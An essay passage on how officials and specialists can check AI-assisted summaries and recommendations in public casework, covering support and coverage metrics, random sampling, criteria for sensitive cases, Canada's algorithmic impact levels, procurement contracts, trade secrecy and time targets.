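Links do the most for an official with one case. In the asylum example, a link from the March detention to page 9 would let the official confirm it in seconds. How well such links work depends on two different measures:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{statements that the linked passage backs up}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

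$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant facts from the file that appear in the summary}}{\text{all relevant facts in the file}}$$

Suppose a summary contains 20 statements and the linked passages back up 19 of them, so its support is 95 per cent. If the file contains 25 relevant facts and those 19 statements each report a different one, its coverage is 76 per cent. An authority that published only the support figure could truthfully describe the summary's citations as 95 per cent accurate, even though 6 of the 25 relevant facts were missing.

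The available results from casework measure neither. In the Home Office's pilot of its policy search tool, officials said it had given enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. In the survey, 79 per cent were confident that its answers accurately represented the country reports. These figures are users' opinions, and the evaluation mentions no separate comparison of the answers with the passages they cited. The tool saved officials 37 minutes per case, so it would be worth spending some of that time on one.

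Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to read the whole file and decide which facts are relevant. Links can help too, if the screen shows the transcript and marks the pages that no statement cites. An official who saw that the summary cited nothing after page 30 would know where to start reading. Applicants could also help. The man in the example would probably notice at once that his second detention was missing, but Alsherif and Deen point out that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.

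EIN reports that an academic reviewing the Home Office's country information on Colombia found that links to some of its sources contained a redirect from ChatGPT. He took this as a sign that someone had used AI to find the sources, and recommended more transparency about it, though he rated the sources as generally good. An official who followed a link from a policy answer back to the country report would reach a genuine passage but wouldn't learn how the Home Office had chosen its evidence.

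Saved versions and prompts are mainly for the specialists who investigate a suspicious result. To repeat it, they need the same model, instructions and settings. For this reason, Young set the randomness to zero and fixed the starting point of the random numbers. Colorado's department kept its model on its own systems, so no outside supplier could replace it without the department's knowledge. An authority that rents a model over the internet should have a contract that requires the supplier to keep a version available and announce any change.

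Specialists can also repeat the test suggested earlier for Marta's file, in which only her nationality changes. With a language model, they would have to run both versions many times, because a single pair of runs might differ by chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a similar test to look for characteristics that change a model's hiring, loan or university admission decisions but do not appear in its stated reasoning. The method finds only characteristics that a person or a program has selected for testing.

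For omissions, the authority has to compare a random sample of summaries with the full files. The size of the sample determines which problems it will find. If a proportion p of summaries have a serious fault, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the pilot's rate of 9 per cent, a sample of 25 summaries has about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one faulty summary. If only 1 per cent are faulty, the chance falls to 22 per cent, and the authority would need to sample about 300 summaries to raise it to 95 per cent. The checker also has to notice the fault. Checkers should read the transcript and write down the facts that matter before they read the summary, because someone who has just read in a summary about an arrest in March may go through 50 pages of transcript looking for that date.

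## Which cases deserve a full check, and what stands in the way?

Comparing a machine-written summary with the whole file can use up the time the summary saves, and an authority with thousands of cases cannot do this for every one. The law does not always require it to. German tax authorities, for example, may consider cost-effectiveness when they decide how far to investigate, as the German parliament's research service explains in *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026).

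German tax offices use this freedom to sort returns. They may process low-risk returns fully automatically, which leaves staff more time for unusual ones, according to Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* adds that an official must check by hand any return the risk software flags. The tax code also requires offices to pick enough returns at random for a full check, and officials must be able to choose others themselves. An office that cannot examine a return straight away can issue the assessment with a review proviso, which leaves the assessment open to correction.

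### Ten thousand recommendations

An invented example illustrates how much time selective checking saves and how many errors it misses. An authority receives 10,000 recommendations a year, and 8 per cent of them are wrong. A full check, in which the official traces the recommendation back to the source documents and the legal rule, takes 45 minutes. A quick check of the main facts on the screen takes five minutes. The authority marks 15 per cent of its cases as sensitive, and errors are as common in these cases as in the rest.

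| Policy | Hours a year | Wrong recommendations that get a full check | Wrong recommendations that get only a quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of every case | 7,500 | 800 | 0 |
| Full check of the 1,500 sensitive cases | 1,833 | 120 | 680 |
| The same, plus 300 other cases picked at random | 2,033 | 144 | 656 |

If an official works about 1,500 hours a year, checking every case would take five officials, and checking only the sensitive ones would take just over one. But the sensitive cases contain 15 per cent of the errors, so marking them has not helped the authority find errors any better than choosing cases at random would.

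It may still be the right policy, because some errors do more harm than others. The 120 errors that get a full check account for 78 per cent of the possible harm if an error in a sensitive case does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere, but only 26 per cent if it does twice as much. The authority has to judge which figure is closer to the truth, because it can't calculate the answer.

The extra cost of reaching one more wrong recommendation depends on how common errors are. If a proportion p of a group's recommendations are wrong, the extra time is:

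$$\frac{45-5}{p}\ \text{minutes}$$

At an error rate of 8 per cent, this comes to 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. In a group where 40 per cent of recommendations were wrong, it would be 100 minutes. An authority that knew where its errors clustered could therefore find many more of them in the same time.

The random sample helps the authority learn this. It costs 200 extra hours and reaches only about 24 wrong recommendations, so it is a poor way to catch errors one at a time. Its value is in what it reveals about the other 8,200 cases. With 24 errors in a sample of n = 300, the 95 per cent range for the error rate is roughly:

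$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{300}}$$

This gives a rate between about 5 and 11 per cent. The authority would know that hundreds of the cases it had treated as routine had wrong recommendations. If nine of the 24 involved claimants with an appointee, it could correct how it matches accounts and reopen every file of that type.

The authority can also use the sample to check whether its criteria miss sensitive cases. Suppose the full checks show that 30 of the 300 sampled cases were sensitive. The authority would then have to assume that around 850 of its 8,500 unmarked cases were sensitive, and change its criteria.

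### What makes a case sensitive

Severity of harm is the easiest criterion to apply, because an authority usually knows from the type of decision what someone could lose. Authorities that use it tend to check refusals, since a benefit claimant seldom suffers from a wrong approval. In child protection, however, a wrongly low risk score can be worse than a wrongly high one, because it may leave a child in danger. Severity does not indicate which cases are likely to contain errors.

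An authority can justify a lighter check if it can correct mistakes later, as German tax offices can under the review proviso. But a decision that can legally be reversed may still do lasting damage. HMRC could restart Child Benefit payments, but a family that had missed its rent in the meantime might already have lost its home. A correction also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and people who rely on a benefit may be slow to complain.

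One reason to consider a claimant's vulnerability is that someone who is ill or cannot read the decision letter is less able to correct an error, so the official's check matters more. But the authority may not learn about an illness until someone opens the file, and collecting health data about everyone just to sort cases would create a new privacy problem. The authority could instead let claimants, their advisers and officials ask for a full check.

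Cases that leave room for legal judgement are easier to identify in advance. The authority knows that a phrase such as "enough to meet essential costs" is open to interpretation, and could mark every refusal that depends on it, including Marta's. But some cases look simple until an official reads the evidence. For example, a claim from a single person can become a dispute over whether the claimant lives with someone as a couple.

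Unlike the other criteria, model uncertainty is supposed to locate errors. Software can send an official the cases whose scores fall close to the threshold, with almost no extra work. However, the scores depend on the recorded data, and false data can move a score far from the threshold. In the invented fraud model, a claimant with one address change, an income mismatch and two late forms has a fraud probability of 0.50, well above the threshold of 0.30. If the mismatch comes from another person's payslip, the correct probability is 0.23 and the claimant should not be flagged. An authority that fully checked only scores between 0.25 and 0.35 would miss this error.

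A sensible policy would start with severity and room for judgement, since both can be seen from the type of decision, and require a full check more readily when the harm would be hard to undo. It could add cases where the model is uncertain, but should never remove a case because the model is confident. If software applies these criteria, its "not sensitive" label is also a recommendation that can be wrong, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

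### How Canada grades systems

Canada's federal government grades whole systems rather than individual cases. Its current questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 safeguard questions worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (25 per cent or less) to Level IV (above 75 per cent).

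The risk questions cover most of the criteria above, including harm to people's rights and income, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and effects on people with disabilities. The level determines what the department must do. Under the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human had to make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

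The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its earlier proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between Levels II and III and added that, at the higher levels, humans should review recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

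The scoring has some odd effects. Questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risk points would reach only 31 per cent, which is Level II. A system with 96 risk points would be at Level III (57 per cent), but good answers about safeguards would lower it to Level II (48 per cent), where the 2023 rule does not require a human to make the final decision. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so knowing less about a system can result in a lower level.

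A system's grade is more useful for deciding how much specialist testing the system needs before anyone uses it than for choosing which cases deserve a full check. A tool that handles small advances might deserve Level II, yet one of its thousands of applicants may have no money for food. An authority would therefore still have to mark the sensitive cases afterwards.

### Showing a record to an official does not publish it

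Authorities and suppliers give several reasons for keeping parts of the process closed, but most are stronger reasons against publishing those parts than against showing them to officials. Officials already read bank statements and doctors' letters in confidence. Similarly, in Canada, the outside experts who review a system must have or be able to obtain security clearance, and the department can publish a plain-language summary instead of their full review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

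Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure should vary with the audience. They discuss how the people affected, the general public and commercial competitors might each use information about an algorithm. Officials are a fourth audience, with a legal duty to use the information well and fewer opportunities to misuse it.

### Trade secrets and supplier contracts

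Many authorities buy their software, and the supplier may refuse to reveal how it works. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues that such partnerships spread decisions over several organisations and that trade secrecy shields the product from scrutiny. If an official asks why a figure looks wrong, the authority may have to ask the supplier, who has no duty to answer.

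But much of what the official needs does not belong to the supplier. The payslip and bank statement are in the authority's own records, and the statute is public. The supplier may have a fair claim to keep a model's weights secret, but that does not stop the authority from linking a figure on the screen to the document it came from. Marta's official does not need the weights either, as long as a specialist can change the nationality in test files and report the results.

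The contract must allow officials to test the software. Canada's 2023 directive reserved the government's right to access and test proprietary software, and to bring in outside reviewers, when an audit, investigation or court case required it. An official with doubts about a single file would first have to persuade someone to open an investigation.

In Europe, authorities can use terms from the European Commission's non-binding *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Under the standard clauses, the supplier has to hand over technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can override it. Other clauses are optional, including those that give the authority real-time access to the logs and the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output. An authority that keeps only the standard clauses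 could therefore receive extensive documentation but have no contractual right to an explanation of the system's output for a particular claimant.

The law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that the EU's model clauses for AI procurement are adequate. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he objects that they set no minimum standard and leave most requirements to future technical standards or to the parties. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he adds that procurement has become a regulatory gatekeeper, a role it cannot carry out effectively. A small authority may also have too little bargaining power to insist on the optional clauses.

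The alternative is to write more specific demands. The City of Amsterdam asks suppliers for technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability, according to *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023). Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the choices and assumptions behind it, and the data its developers used, according to Legal AIR's *AI systems in procurement*. This information would help a specialist judge the design, but an official would still need a way to trace a claimant's figure to its source.

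Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, explain how an authority could write such a need into a contract. The authority should specify what the system must explain, to whom and when, because the supplier will decide these points if the demand for transparency is vague. The authority turns each principle into a requirement and then into a clause, which can set a minimum, a basis for comparing bids or a test that the product must pass before delivery. Their example is a case-handling system in which staff can override every recommendation and the software logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

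For the misfiled payslip, the authority's contract could require the software to let officials open the source of any figure from the screen where it appears. Before accepting the software, the authority could give ordinary caseworkers 20 files with planted errors and see whether they can trace the errors. Abbasi and colleagues developed their framework from earlier literature and have not tested it, so nobody knows yet whether such clauses would remain in the contract after negotiations or how much they would add to the price.

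Authorities with older contracts are in a weaker position, but a claim of trade secrecy does not automatically prevent disclosure. Clyde & Co's *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access* (2025) explains that in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU Court of Justice required a proportionality test where disclosure would affect trade secrets or other people's data. The case concerned the rights of the person affected, but a supplier would still find it hard to argue that it may always withhold trade secrets from the official who answers for the decision.

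### Applicants who game the system

DWP withholds its model's architecture for fear of helping fraudsters, and German authorities keep the technical details of their tax risk software secret. Disclosing some details would help fraudsters. For example, if taxpayers knew that a tax office never examined deductions below €500, some would falsely claim €499.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behaviour that gets people results they do not deserve. Hiding a change of address is gaming, but returning forms on time because late forms raise a fraud score is not. An authority should therefore ask how an applicant could use each detail. Many details offer little opportunity for gaming, since applicants cannot easily change their age or the date their job ended.

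They also warn that an authority may cite the risk of gaming to hide bias or poor work. They suggest that it first disclose error rates and differences in results between groups, since these wouldn't help anyone cheat. If the figures looked suspicious, the authority would have to justify them or disclose more. For the hardship grants, a table of refusals by nationality would have revealed signs of a problem without showing any applicant how to get a grant.

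None of this is a good reason to keep fraud indicators from all officials. Some officials might leak them, but the authority already trusts them with claimants' bank details and can log who opens a record. Lutter and Kreth (2015) raised a different concern about secrecy on behalf of German judges' associations, while the government was preparing its law on automated taxation. They objected that secret instructions and unpublished risk rules would shift too much power from parliament to the administration. Even if an official can check a case against a secret instruction, outsiders cannot check whether the instruction is lawful.

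### Other people's data

Some checks need information about people other than the claimant. An official has to see the name on a payslip to know that it belongs to someone else, and someone has to compare Marta's and Jan's files to learn that the software treats them differently.

The official seldom needs the other person's whole record. For the payslip, the name and date of birth are enough, and the software could hide the wages until the official confirms whose payslip it is. For the comparison, a specialist can use files without names and tell the official only that the software recommends payment for citizens with similar savings. In a small town, a description of an unusual household may identify it even without names, so the specialist could combine several years of cases or test invented ones.

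### Too much information and too little skill

Even if officials can open every record, showing them everything at once could overload them. The software could display the few facts on which the outcome depends, link each to its source, and keep the rest a click away. Abbasi and colleagues likewise want contracts to limit the mental effort a system requires when time is short. Officials may never open the links, but the authority can count how often they do. If nobody has opened a link in 500 sensitive cases, the authority would have reason to ask why.

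According to Abbasi and colleagues, users also range from experts to generalist civil servants, and those who do not understand a system may trust it too much or ignore it. Canada's 2023 directive based training on the system's level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with proof that staff had completed them. The 2024 proposal would have given every user some training for their role.

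The training could be modest, because officials do not have to read code to learn that "left the UK" may mean only that someone booked a trip, or that most claimants with a score of 0.38 are innocent. Half a day spent on real files containing such mistakes would probably teach this better than a lecture on neural networks, though none of the experiments on officials tested it.

### Time targets

A manager can undo all these arrangements by setting a bad target. In the invented authority, 1,833 hours for 10,000 cases is an average of 11 minutes each. If that average becomes everyone's target, an official with 30 per cent sensitive cases will need 17 minutes on average and appear slow. The easiest way to catch up is to give sensitive cases a quick check. Abbasi and colleagues warn that time pressure can make oversight unusable even when the software provides it.

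Managers need to control costs and backlogs, and a claimant who waits six months for a perfect decision is also harmed. Managers could set separate targets for full and quick checks, and have a second official repeat a few of the full ones. They should also account for the cost of checking before they approve a system. Smith mentions a British tool for detecting sham marriages that considerably reduced staff numbers and initial processing times. An authority that has already cut staff will struggle to find time for full checks, however carefully it selects the cases.

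### What the official takes on trust

Even a 45-minute check leaves out most of what specialists know about a system, so the practical solution is to divide the work. Specialists certify the system by testing its formulas, comparing the coded rules with the statute and measuring how results differ between groups. This work can uncover what an official cannot tell from one file, such as the software having two savings cut-offs. The official checks whether the facts belong to this person, whether the evidence supports each finding and whether the law allows the outcome in this case. These checks depend on details the specialists do not know, such as the seizure at the departure gate.

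The official then has to trust that the specialists tested the system properly, that their tests included people like this claimant, and that nobody has changed the software since. This trust can be badly misplaced, as it was for the probation officers who used OxRec.

Officials have always depended on experts in this way, but they can go back to a health professional with a question. An official who uses software likewise needs to be able to question a named specialist, who has to reply before the decision is due. The certificate should state the version it covers, the date, the tests and the groups on whom the system performed poorly. It should lapse when the supplier changes the software, which is why Abbasi and colleagues want contracts to require approval of updates and notice to users.

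Officials' doubts also have to reach the specialists. The 2024 Canadian proposal would have required departments to record when staff override a system and use those records to find and correct problems. Such records might have exposed the software fault in Allegheny County much sooner.

The official can accept a current certificate as evidence that the system generally works, but not as evidence about the claimant. If the certificate has lapsed or does not cover people in this claimant's situation, the official should disregard the recommendation and decide from the file.
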